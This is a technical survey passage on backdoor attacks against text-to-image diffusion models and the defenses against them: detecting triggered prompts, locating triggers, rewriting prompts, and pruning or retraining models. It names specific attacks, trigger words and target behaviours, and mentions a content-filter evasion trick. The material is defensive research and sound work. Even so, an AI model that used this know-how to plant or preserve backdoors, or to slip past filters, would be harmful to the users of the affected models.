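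NDDL's 58.7 percent for noise alone is hard to reconcile with the 93.8 percent that TNC-Detect, which uses only noise, got on BadT2I's invisible character. NDDL's noise summary includes nearly the same quantity, the change in predicted noise since the previous step, but averages it with other measurements. NDDL then tests whether each value could be predicted from the previous one, while TNC-Detect compares each value directly with what is normal at that timestep. The two evaluations also used different model versions and prompts.

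Training a predictor helped in NDDL. Raw differences between consecutive summaries gave the worst results, a predictor that wasn't given the timestep did better, and the full version did best. Accuracy stayed between 97.7 and 99.0 percent across four common samplers.

### Which steps reveal the most

NDDL worked best from step 16 to step 30 of 50, less well in the later steps, and worst in the first 15. Its designers suggest that the trigger has not yet had enough effect in the early steps, and that clean prompts vary so much in the late steps that a disturbance is harder to detect.

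This appears to contradict the other detectors. NaviT2I relies on the first step and DAA on roughly the first six. The TNC-Detect paper places the disturbance from BadT2I in the first 20 percent of the process, the same period in which NDDL did worst on that attack. It places the disturbances from EvilEdit and the personalization attack within the first 60 percent.

These findings could all be right because the methods measure different things. A trigger can change attention or neuron activity immediately, but NDDL measures departures from the expected next step, and generation that starts out differently can still develop predictably for a while. Earlier detection also saves computation. DAA can stop a triggered request after about six steps, while a detector that uses steps 16 to 30 must let the model complete up to 60 percent of the generation first.

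## Locating a text trigger, or rewriting prompts to break it

Flagging a triggered prompt protects one request, but the backdoor stays in the model. Some repair methods require the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025), for example, describes a repair that takes the trigger phrase, or at least part of it, as an input. Elijah and its successors can recover a noise trigger from the model's weights, but hardly any comparable methods exist for text triggers. Most researchers instead look for the trigger inside a prompt that a detector has already flagged. Others skip detection and alter every prompt, hoping to break any trigger it contains.

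### Why searching through words is harder than searching through noise

Gradient descent can't adjust a word in small steps as it can a pixel, so a defender would have to test whole tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, which makes about 2.4 billion possible two-token triggers, and each further token multiplies that number by 49,408. At about 14 seconds per image, testing each token on its own would take eight days, and testing every pair would take more than a thousand years.

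The defender would also have to recognize the target among those images without knowing what it is. Elijah avoids this problem by using the distribution shift, which text triggers don't cause. In their survey, Truong and colleagues judged that the input space is usually too large for methods that search for a trigger.

*Assimilation Matters* introduces AMDET, the closest equivalent to trigger inversion for text. AMDET searches for a vector instead of a word, because gradient descent cannot adjust discrete words. A text encoder first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then processes all the embeddings together. AMDET takes ordinary prompts such as "A human portrait", inserts one extra embedding right after the start marker, and adjusts it by gradient descent while keeping the encoder's weights fixed.

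The search needs a goal that doesn't depend on the attacker's target. AMDET looks for assimilation in the encoder's output vectors, which it measures as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens:

Sim = (1/N²) · Σ_i Σ_j cos(x_i, x_j)

Here x_i is the output vector for token i, and N is the number of tokens. Triggered prompts typically scored around 0.8, and clean prompts lower. An embedding that causes assimilation in many different prompts is therefore a sign of a backdoor.

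AMDET had an F1 of 89.9 on 3,600 models, some backdoored and some harmlessly fine-tuned, and each scan took about five minutes on an RTX 4090. It also found embeddings in OpenAI's official CLIP that behave like triggers although nobody planted them. AMDET filters these out by examining how the loss changes around each embedding it finds.

AMDET scans only the text encoder, so it cannot find backdoors such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, which leave the encoder unchanged. It also assumes that one fixed trigger sends every prompt to the same target. Even when it succeeds, the recovered embedding may not match any real token. In that case, the defender knows that the encoder has a backdoor and roughly what the target is, but not which word to look for in prompts.

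### Halving a flagged prompt

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, the defender needs to search only a few dozen tokens instead of the full vocabulary of 49,408. T2IShield (Wang et al.) searches by repeatedly splitting the prompt in half, assuming that the half containing the trigger still produces the target.

Suppose the flagged prompt is "a blonde man with glasses near beach latte", and "latte" makes the model draw a fixed picture. The search generates an image from "a blonde man with" and uses CLIP to compare it with the image from the full prompt. The two don't match, so it tries "glasses near beach latte", which does match. It then splits this half, keeps "beach latte", and splits again to find "latte". This takes three rounds and six extra images. If neither half matches in a round, the search treats the prompt as a false alarm.

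In tests on RickRolling and VillanDiffusion, the search had an F1 of 86.4 at a similarity threshold of 0.85. Wang and colleagues considered it too slow to run on every prompt.

The search is poorly suited to EvilEdit. It keeps splitting the prompt until one token is left, but the trigger "beautiful cat" works only as a pair. The rest of the prompt also still affects the image. If "a beautiful cat walking among people" produces a zebra in a crowd, "a beautiful cat" produces a zebra without the crowd, and the two images may not look similar enough to count as a match.

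### Scoring each word

GrainPS, the detector by Xu and colleagues, identifies the suspected trigger when it flags a prompt, so it needs no separate search. The table compares the F1 scores of GrainPS and T2IShield's search for identifying the trigger on the same prompts.

| Attack | Naming the trigger, T2IShield | Naming the trigger, GrainPS | Flagging the prompt, GrainPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 79.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
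| VillanDiffusion | 91.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Personalization | 9.4 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| EvilEdit | 0 | 83.6 | 86.9 |

GrainPS scores almost as high for identifying the trigger as for flagging the prompt, so when it correctly flags a prompt, it usually identifies the right word too. Counting the suspicious pairs each word appears in helps. When Xu and colleagues flagged any word that appeared in even one suspicious pair, F1 fell by 8.0 points on the personalization attack and 9.9 points on EvilEdit, because clean prompts also contain a few suspicious pairs.

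NaviT2I also scores each word by masking it, and Zhai and colleagues treat the words with unusually high scores as the likeliest triggers.

The NDDL detector, from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, replaces each word with one that carries little meaning, such as "the", "some" or "of". If the replaced word was the trigger, generation should become predictable again and the prompt's suspicion score S should fall. Any single substitute might disturb the prompt in its own way, so NDDL first tries the candidates on clean prompts and keeps only those that hardly change the score. The score for word i is

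C_i = S(prompt) − median of S(prompt with word i replaced)

where the median covers all the remaining substitutes. Suppose a prompt scores 0.50. Replacing "latte" with three different substitutes gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30, so its C is 0.38. Replacing "beach" gives 0.47, 0.48 and 0.55, so its C is only 0.02. NDDL names every word whose C is above a threshold.

This takes a lot of computation. With nine substitutes, a ten-word prompt has 90 altered versions. Running NDDL on each version through step 30 of 50, the last step of the period in which it works best, would take as much computation as generating 54 images. NaviT2I would need 11 runs of the denoising network for the same prompt.

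### Recovering the whole trigger

The NDDL paper compares the three methods by exact recovery, the share of triggered prompts in which a method identifies every token of the trigger. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Form of trigger | Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | BadT2I | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens ("cool car") | MasqLoRA | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
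| Special character | RickRolling | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence ("I like this photo.") | BadT2I | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

The sentence was the hardest trigger for all three methods, and NDDL's lead was largest on it. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, recovery of the sentence fell to 84.3 percent for NDDL and 80.7 percent for NaviT2I. On two transformer-based generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, NDDL recovered RickRolling's trigger character about 87 percent of the time and NaviT2I between 75 and 79 percent.

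The scores for the older methods don't quite fit their published designs. T2IShield's search ends with one token, so it should never recover "cool car" in full, and NaviT2I skips common words such as "I" and "this", which are part of the sentence trigger. The NDDL researchers presumably adapted both methods. Their definition of exact recovery also doesn't mention words wrongly flagged as part of the trigger. If those words don't count against a method, it could get a perfect score by flagging the whole prompt.

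Some triggers have no fixed words to identify, such as the sentence structures that activate IBA and the meanings that activate the attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

### Misspelling and translating every prompt

If altering a prompt breaks the trigger, a service could alter every prompt and never have to decide which ones are suspicious. It would need no access to the model's weights. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested this idea, which they call textual perturbation. Their program edits the prompt before it reaches the text encoder, in up to three stages:

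- It replaces look-alike foreign characters with the English letters they resemble. This removes RickRolling's triggers directly.
- It swaps words for synonyms or translates some of them, so "white cat" might become "white gato".
- It deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random. "Beautiful car" becomes "beautful car", which the model still draws as a car.

They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered prompts and the FID on clean ones.

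| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Either of two look-alikes of "o" | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| Personalization | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Personalization | A made-up word, "V" | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |

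Chew and colleagues used different settings for different attacks. For "latte coffee" they changed every word and set no limit on how much the meaning could change, while for RickRolling they changed half the words and set a strict limit. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose settings this way. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that a single set of settings would be more realistic and leave finding one to future work.

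The improvement in FID is also misleading because FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. If a misspelling turns "cat" into "car", a realistic image of a car won't hurt the score much, even though the user asked for a cat.

*Trigger without Trace* (2025), the paper that introduced IBA, used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, to measure how well the images matched the prompts. When the program could change every word, both scores fell sharply on clean prompts. IBA still succeeded 35 percent of the time, perhaps because swapping and misspelling words leaves much of a sentence's grammar intact. The paper concluded that the defense was strong but impractical.

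### PEPPER keeps the picture and changes the words

Chew and colleagues explained their first results by noting that planting the backdoor moves the trigger's vector in the text encoder to the target and away from its old neighbors. A close synonym such as "beautiful automobile" should therefore be safe. A year later, they found that this does not hold for every attack. An EvilEdit model that generates a zebra for "beautiful cat" also generates one for "pretty neko."

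EvilEdit's method suggests why. Its edited cross-attention matrix, W′, sends the trigger's vector c to the target's key or value, k. A phrase with a nearby vector c + d then gives

W′(c + d) = k + W′d

which is close to k as long as W′d is small. The backdoor therefore affects a whole neighborhood of similar phrases, and a rewritten prompt has to leave that neighborhood to be safe.

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to break triggers by replacing words in the prompt with others that mean something different but describe something that looks the same, such as "beige beverage" for "latte". The idea comes from a technique for getting past content filters, in which a user asks for watermelon juice to get something that looks like blood.

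PEPPER also lengthens the prompt with small details. The attention weights at each position in the image add up to one, so more words leave less attention for the trigger. If all words got equal attention, a trigger word would have a weight of 0.2 in a five-word prompt and 0.04 in a 25-word prompt. Equal attention is least realistic for triggers that dominate the prompt.

The researchers tested short prompts, which were "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long prompts, which added the trigger to one of 100 MS-COCO captions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured using CLIP.

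| Attack | Trigger | Short, undefended | Short, PEPPER | Long, undefended | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | First look-alike of "o" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| RickRolling | Second look-alike of "o" | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | "V" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
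| Personalization | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Personalization | "V" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

PEPPER stopped RickRolling and the personalization attack almost completely. EvilEdit hardly worked in long prompts even without a defense, so only the short prompts test PEPPER against it. Length may not be the only reason EvilEdit failed in the long prompts. The researchers attached triggers to unrelated captions, and a model may leave out a cat mentioned after a description of another scene.

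PEPPER fails most clearly on "latte coffee", the trigger for a VillanDiffusion backdoor. In one example, it rewrote the trigger as a cup of "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage". Such rewrites removed the trigger words, but most of the long prompts and all of the short ones still produced the target. The backdoor apparently responds to anything that resembles milky coffee, so a rewrite that preserves the intended picture also preserves the trigger. A trigger defined by meaning could survive rewriting for the same reason, but the PEPPER tests did not include one.

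Simpler rewriting did much worse. On short prompts with EvilEdit's "mb pen" trigger, synonym replacement and plain paraphrasing by a language model both left the ASR at 100 percent. The earlier textual perturbation reduced it to 63 percent, but its FID was 85.1, compared with 38.0 for PEPPER and 12.1 with no defense. This trigger may have been especially hard to break with synonym replacement because "mb" has no obvious synonym.

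PEPPER can use Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a service can run itself, instead of a large commercial model. With Qwen3-8B, the ASR on long prompts was 74 percent for "latte coffee", 24 percent for VillanDiffusion's "V" and at most 10 percent for every other trigger.

### The cost to honest users

PEPPER changes every prompt, whereas a detector's false alarm affects only one. On long prompts, PEPPER raised FID by 8 to 10 points for every backdoored model. The largest increase on short prompts was 29 points, for EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" model. Chew and colleagues attribute the large increases to small differences in style, since a short prompt such as "a photo of a beautiful car" fits many different pictures.

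Their published examples also show larger changes. A request for a beautiful car became a "stunning metallic chariot", and a stone tower became a granite pillar. A caption about a person lying on a bed is paired with a rewrite about a wooden workstation that mentions neither the person nor the bed, though the researchers may have mismatched the captions. The made-up word "sks" became a set of sporting rifles, because the SKS is a rifle. A user who had taught the model to draw their dog under that name would get rifles instead.

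The human evaluation doesn't show how often such changes matter, because the three evaluators did not judge whether the images matched the original requests. They judged only whether each of 200 images contained the attacker's target. They agreed with CLIP 99 percent of the time, which supports the success rates in the table.

Textual perturbation can stop RickRolling just by replacing foreign look-alike characters. This hardly affects an English prompt, but it would garble one written in Armenian or Russian.

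A service could leave most honest users' prompts unchanged by rewriting only those that a detector flags, but it would then miss whatever the detector misses. Chew and colleagues tested PEPPER together with UFID and with T2IShield. Adding UFID reduced the success rate of the "latte coffee" trigger to 9 percent on long prompts and zero on short ones, because UFID is good at catching triggers that always produce the same picture. The paper's claim that this combination reduced the success of every attack on short prompts to zero holds only with GPT-4o as the judge. With CLIP, "beautiful cat" still succeeded 30 percent of the time.

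When T2IShield was added to PEPPER, FID on long prompts for the RickRolling and personalization models returned to about 23, almost the same as without a defense, as would be expected if PEPPER left most clean prompts unchanged. The combination also stopped the personalization attack completely. T2IShield rarely flags that attack's prompts, so PEPPER must have rewritten triggered prompts that T2IShield missed. A real service cannot rewrite the triggered prompts its detector misses without also rewriting the clean ones.

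## Removing noise-triggered backdoors from a model

Rewriting prompts leaves the backdoor in the model and does not stop triggers in the starting noise. A backdoored model still works well on ordinary noise, so a defender who has recovered a noise trigger may want to repair the model rather than discard it. Elijah retrains the network to ignore the trigger, and Diff-Cleanse removes the parts of the network that respond to it.

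### Why more training on clean images fails

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean images and hope it forgets the backdoor. An and colleagues tried this on models with BadDiffusion backdoors, using 10 percent of the clean data and three combinations of trigger and target. The attack success rate stayed close to 100 percent throughout. Clean fine-tuning also failed against the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*.

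A likely reason is that clean training almost never includes anything like a triggered input. In the TERD example, a 14×14 patch puts triggered noise 14 standard deviations away from clean noise. The network can therefore keep its response to triggered inputs while learning from ordinary ones.

Many companies fine-tune downloaded models on their own images. An and colleagues give the example of a start-up that does this and then sells access to the resulting model. The fine-tuning would probably not disable a backdoor in the downloaded model.

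### Elijah's removal loss

Elijah uses the recovered trigger τ to show the network the inputs that clean training leaves out. An and colleagues first considered minimizing the difference between the network's outputs on triggered and clean noise:

‖M(ε + τ) − M(ε)‖

Suppose the trigger raises a pixel by 1 and the noise there is 0.3. A BadDiffusion network outputs 0.8 with the trigger and 0.3 without it. Training could make these outputs match by lowering the output with the trigger to 0.3, which removes the backdoor, or by raising the output without it to 0.8, which ruins normal generation.

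To rule out the second solution, Elijah makes a copy of the network, M_f, and freezes its weights. The copy has the backdoor too, but it responds correctly to clean noise, so its clean output can serve as a fixed reference. The full loss is the sum of three terms:

- **Removal:** ‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖ pulls the response to triggered noise toward the copy's response to clean noise.
- **Preservation:** ‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖ keeps the response to clean noise where it was.
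- **Ordinary training:** the standard diffusion loss on clean images, at all timesteps.

The first two terms use only timestep T, like Elijah's search for the trigger, so they don't require running the sampler.

TrojDiff trains the network to predict only the noise, but the attack also weakens that noise, so the network learns to scale it back up. Elijah adds the trigger to full-strength noise, so the network would probably predict too much noise, giving the removal term an error to correct.

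### Disabling one trigger leaves others

The first two terms work very quickly. In one test on a BadDiffusion model, after 20 updates the attacker's stop sign trigger no longer produced the target image, a hat. But An and colleagues searched the repaired model again and found a different trigger that still produced the hat.

The two terms train the network only on the recovered trigger and only at the first denoising step. The network can satisfy them by no longer responding to patterns similar to that trigger, while the weights that produce the hat in later steps may hardly change. A sufficiently different pattern can then still make the model generate the hat.

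In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in image classifiers. They measured how the original trigger shifts a classifier's internal features, then searched for other image changes that cause the same shift. Even when defenses had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, these alternatives still worked more than 90 percent of the time. They conclude that defenses should remove the shared direction in the classifier's features, since many different patterns can cause a shift along it.

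The classifier result is somewhat uncertain because small, carefully chosen changes can fool clean classifiers too. Abad and colleagues therefore checked that their alternatives moved the features in the backdoor's direction. The evidence from Elijah is more direct, since a clean model would not be expected to turn a particular noise pattern into the attacker's hat.

An and colleagues suggest that more updates might remove the remaining triggers. They expect many updates with only the first two terms to harm normal images, so they add the third term to protect image quality during longer training. With all three terms, ASR fell to zero within five epochs (passes through the training images). This ASR was measured with the attacker's own trigger, so it doesn't show whether a new search would find yet another working trigger.

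### Training a generator on its own images

The third term needs clean images, which someone who downloads a model may not have. The defender can generate this training data by running the backdoored model on clean noise, because the attacker had to preserve the model's normal behavior for anyone to accept it. This wouldn't work with a classifier, which outputs only labels.

An and colleagues compared using generated images with using 10 percent of the real data, keeping the number of images the same. The curves for ASR and for structural similarity to the target (SSIM) overlapped, and FID followed a similar trend. *Diff-Cleanse* also found no significant difference between real and generated images in repairing models with VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff backdoors.

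Training a backdoored model on images it generated from clean noise works as a defense only if the backdoor stays inactive on that noise. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger in the starting noise. The model inserts small malicious details into some images of a chosen class, at a rate the attacker sets. A defender who generated training data with such a model would therefore retrain it on some of those altered images.

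### Elijah's removal results

The table shows the changes An and colleagues measured after the full repair, relative to the backdoored model. An ASR change of −100 percent means the attack stopped working, and an FID change of +10 percent means an FID of 10 would become 11.

| Attack | Model | Change in ASR | Change in SSIM | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −99% | 0% |
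| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −96% | +4% |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −96% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | −96% | −90% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −99% | −31% |
| VillanDiffusion | Deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −100% | +17% |

The weakest result is for NCSN. If its backdoor originally worked every time, about 4 in 100 triggered samples would still produce the target after the repair. The repair also made its images worse, which An and colleagues attribute to this type of model being more sensitive to training on small datasets.

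The reported average FID increase is only 3 percent, but that average includes the latent diffusion models, whose FID fell by 31 percent. Without them, the average increase is 8.5 percent. For the deterministic samplers, FID rose by 14 to 25 percent.

FID is also noisy in these tests because An and colleagues calculated it from only 2,048 images per model. When they varied the share of corrupted training data, FID changed by between −11 and +20 percent, with no clear pattern. ASR fell to zero at every share and for all seven sizes of white-square trigger they tested.

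Elijah's repair is limited by how well it finds the trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* found Elijah entirely ineffective against the paper's own attack, and *Diff-Cleanse* describes Elijah's removal as limited to attacks with one fixed target image. Lin and colleagues later tested the removal independently in their BackdoorDM benchmark.

### How Diff-Cleanse chooses what to cut

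Diff-Cleanse removes whole channels, the parallel units that make up each layer of the denoising network. It targets channels that matter a lot for triggered inputs but little for clean ones.

Testing each channel by deleting it and running the network again would take too long, so Diff-Cleanse estimates the effect from gradients. If a weight θ_k has gradient g_k, setting it to zero changes the loss by roughly θ_k·g_k. The channel's importance is the sum over its weights:

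I = Σ_k |θ_k · g_k|

Here g_k is the sum of the gradients from timesteps 950 to 1,000. Diff-Cleanse calculates I once with clean inputs and once with inputs that contain the recovered trigger. The attacker's target is unknown, but this hardly matters at such noisy timesteps, as in TERD's first stage.

Suppose a channel has weights of 0.5 and −0.2. On triggered inputs, their gradients are 0.8 and 1.0, so the channel's importance is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. On clean inputs, the gradients are 0.1 and 0.05, so its importance is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The difference of 0.54 makes it a good candidate for removal. A second channel that scores 0.90 on triggered inputs and 0.85 on clean ones matters more to the backdoor than the first, but it stays because normal generation depends on it almost as much.

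Diff-Cleanse removes the 1 to 2 percent of channels in each layer with the largest differences, or about three to five channels in a layer of 256. The paper compares this with Diff-Pruning, a method for shrinking diffusion models that removes the channels least important to clean generation, without using the trigger. Diff-Pruning had to remove 5 to 13 percent of the channels to eliminate the backdoor, and removing only 2 percent left the backdoor largely intact.

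Removing a channel entirely also worked better than setting its weights to zero. In one example, zeroing the channels most sensitive to the trigger changed the backdoor without removing it, and the target started to appear even in images made from clean noise. Zeroed weights can also grow back during later training, which may be why backdoors often returned after fine-tuning.

### Restoring image quality after pruning

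Pruning lowers the quality of the normal images a model generates, so Diff-Cleanse fine-tunes the pruned network for 40 epochs on images the model generated before pruning. It uses 6,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CelebA-HQ. The loss combines ordinary diffusion training with a term that matches the pruned network's predictions to those of the unpruned one. The unpruned network still has the backdoor, but it receives only clean inputs during fine-tuning. The second term reduced the FID increase in all eight groups of models tested. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, the increase fell from 5.81 to 3.96 points.

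The table compares the two pruning methods after fine-tuning. The changes in ASR were the same for both.

| Attack | Model | Change in ASR | FID increase, Diff-Pruning | FID increase, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | 8.37 | 3.50 |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | −1.00 | 8.03 | 3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion | Deterministic samplers, CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
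| VillanDiffusion | Deterministic samplers, CelebA-HQ | −0.93 | 6.82 | 3.99 |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | −0.94 | 7.89 | 3.62 |
| VillanDiffusion | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −0.96 | 6.45 | 3.83 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | 6.44 | 4.05 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CIFAR-10 | −0.91 | 8.49 | 2.84 |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CelebA | −0.89 | 5.51 | 3.16 |
| TrojDiff | DDIM, CelebA | −0.78 | 7.02 | 3.95 |

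These appear to be absolute changes, unlike Elijah's. Both methods can reportedly remove the backdoor completely, so −0.78 probably means that ASR fell from 78 percent to zero. Complete removal would also explain why the two methods have identical figures in every row. TrojDiff's starting rates on CelebA may be lower partly because the classifier that judged whether an image belonged to the target class was only about 80 percent accurate.

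The results challenge the argument in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* that pruning fails because the backdoor and normal denoising share neurons. Diff-Cleanse suggests that a defender can use a recovered trigger to separate the two well enough to prune the backdoor. But the two papers tested different attacks, and the 40 epochs of fine-tuning may have repaired much of the damage from pruning.

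### Retraining or pruning

Neither repair needs real images, but both need a recovered trigger. Pruning appears to be more tolerant of a poor one. In the Diff-Cleanse tests, it brought ASR close to zero even when the recovered trigger rarely produced the target. Such a trigger apparently still activates many of the same channels as the attacker's. For the same reason, pruning might also disable other triggers, but ASR was measured only with the attacker's own trigger, so the figures don't show whether it does.

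On a V100 GPU, Diff-Cleanse took about a minute to score and prune the channels of a CIFAR-10 model and around 40 minutes to fine-tune it, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the backdoored models from scratch. Elijah's retraining should be quicker, because it needed at most five epochs to stop the attack, while Diff-Cleanse fine-tunes for 40 epochs.

Elijah also seems to do less damage to normal images than Diff-Cleanse. The BadDiffusion model that Chou and colleagues used to test clipping on CIFAR-10 had an FID of about 9. Diff-Cleanse's average increase of 3.5 points would be nearly 40 percent of that, while An and colleagues report almost no change with Elijah for the same attack and dataset. The comparison is rough because the papers used different models and numbers of images. Diff-Cleanse compares its repair with Diff-Pruning but not with Elijah.

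The defender must also decide how much of the model to prune. Diff-Cleanse pruned the smallest share that eliminated the backdoor. A real defender could check whether the backdoor was gone only by using the recovered trigger, and even if that trigger no longer produced the target, the attacker's trigger still might.

### Newer repair methods

Few of the later defenses against noise triggers include a repair. The framework in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, for instance, detects backdoors but does not remove them. *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, *Applied Sciences*, May 2026) introduces an exception, DIFFDEFEND. It searches for the trigger at three timesteps instead of one, but its repair is essentially Elijah's. The repair uses the same three terms, with weights of 1, 1 and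 0.1, and runs for 20 iterations.

Yang and colleagues report that their repair left an average ASR of 2 percent, compared with 13 percent for Elijah and 28 percent for direct fine-tuning. They credit the improvement over Elijah to a more accurate trigger. However, An and colleagues found that Elijah's repair almost always reduced ASR to zero and that fine-tuning left it near 100 percent. Both papers report the same numbers of clean and backdoored models, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why their baseline results differ.

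The paper has other inconsistencies. Its formula for the relative change in ASR divides by the ASR after the repair. With that formula, a fall from 100 to 2 percent would give −49, not the reported values of around −0.98, so the researchers presumably divided by the original ASR. They also say the change in FID was 0.12 smaller than with direct fine-tuning, but their final scores, 3.12 and 3.45, differ by 0.33. They list a need for real data among Elijah's limitations, although An and colleagues had shown that generated images work just as well.

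A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues' proof that the repair eliminates the backdoor covers only the recovered trigger. They show that if the removal term reaches zero, the network responds to noise with that trigger exactly as it originally responded to clean noise. The proof does not cover any other trigger, including the attacker's own if the search did not recover it exactly. The third term is also optional in their algorithm, and without it the repair uses the same two terms and the same number of updates that left a second working trigger in An and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues do not report searching their repaired models for new triggers.

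Aiken and colleagues' review of earlier work describes LITeN, a defense that gets the trigger from incoming requests instead of searching the model's weights for it. LITeN finds noise samples with small local irregularities by using a Fourier transform, which breaks the noise into spatial frequencies. It then estimates the trigger from the difference between suspicious and clean noise, and fine-tunes the model on clean samples with this trigger laid over them. Because LITeN relies on incoming requests, the defender can't begin the repair until someone has sent triggered noise.

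Against text triggers, Diff-Cleanse has limited effect, according to *Sealing The Backdoor*, which proposes a separate repair for them.

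## Removing text-triggered backdoors from a model

Diff-Cleanse can prune the channels that respond to a stop sign in the starting noise because honest users don't need that response, but many text triggers contain words that honest users do need. For example, an EvilEdit model might draw a zebra for "beautiful cat". A full repair would make the phrase produce a beautiful cat again without changing the model's pictures for "cat", "beautiful dog" or any other prompt.

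The attack success rate (ASR) measures only part of this. A repaired model that drew an empty street for "beautiful cat" would have an ASR of zero, even though it failed to draw the cat the user asked for.

### Giving the trigger the meaning of an empty prompt

Once T2IShield has located a trigger word, Wang and colleagues treat it as an unwanted concept and edit the model so that the word has no more effect than an empty prompt. They tried two existing editing methods. UCE changes the cross-attention layers, and ReFACT changes the text encoder.

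Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE to remove things like artists' styles and nudity from image generators. Like EvilEdit, it calculates new matrices W_K and W_V directly, without training. For each matrix, it minimizes

Σ_E ‖W·c_i − v_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

Here E is the list of concepts to change, P is the list of concepts to preserve, and each c is a concept's vector from the text encoder. The defender chooses the new output v_i. T2IShield sets it to W_old·c_0, where c_0 is the vector of the empty prompt. For a single trigger c, the solution works out to

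W = W_old + (W_old·c_0 − W_old·c) · cᵀ(S + ccᵀ)⁻¹

where S is the sum of c_j·c_jᵀ over the preserved concepts. The first bracket is the correction that the trigger needs, and the rest sets how much of that correction every other vector receives.

Suppose all vectors have length 1, the trigger "beautiful cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "cat", and S contains only a weak constraint of 0.1 in every direction. "Beautiful cat" then gets 91 percent of the intended correction and "cat" gets 82 percent, so the edit nearly erases ordinary cats too. Adding "cat" to the preserved list reduces its correction to about 23 percent, but also reduces the correction to "beautiful cat" to about 73 percent.

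Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, wanted to update outdated facts, such as who the model draws as the president of the United States. ReFACT changes one matrix in one layer of the text encoder, 0.24 percent of the model's parameters. It treats this matrix as a lookup table that returns a value for each key:

W_new = W + (v* − W·k*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The key k* is the trigger's average representation at that layer over several prompts. Gradient descent finds a value v* that brings the encoder's output for the trigger close to its output for the replacement text and keeps it away from its outputs for unrelated texts. The matrix C summarizes ordinary keys and limits how much the edit affects them. Multiplying W_new by k* gives exactly v*.

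Wang and colleagues tested both methods on eight triggers for each of two attacks. They also used CLIP to compare images generated from the same prompts with and without the trigger. The table gives the average for each attack.

| Attack | Repair | ASR | Similarity to clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | None | 95% | 0.51 |
| RickRolling | UCE | 0% | 0.53 |
| RickRolling | ReFACT | 0% | 0.90 |
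| VillanDiffusion | None | 98.5% | 0.50 |
| VillanDiffusion | UCE | 41% | 0.53 |
| VillanDiffusion | ReFACT | 1% | 0.80 |

UCE stopped the RickRolling attack, but the images matched the user's request little better than before. On VillanDiffusion, the triggers "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko" still worked every time, so the edit to the text encoder is the one that works.

Wang and colleagues suggest that triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are harder to represent in cross-attention than in the text encoder. That can't be the whole explanation, since the triggers "coffee" and "kitty" are ordinary words. It may also matter that CLIP computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so a trigger has already altered the later vectors by the time they reach cross-attention. UCE corrects the response to the trigger's own vector, while ReFACT makes its correction inside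 the encoder, where it can still spread to later tokens.

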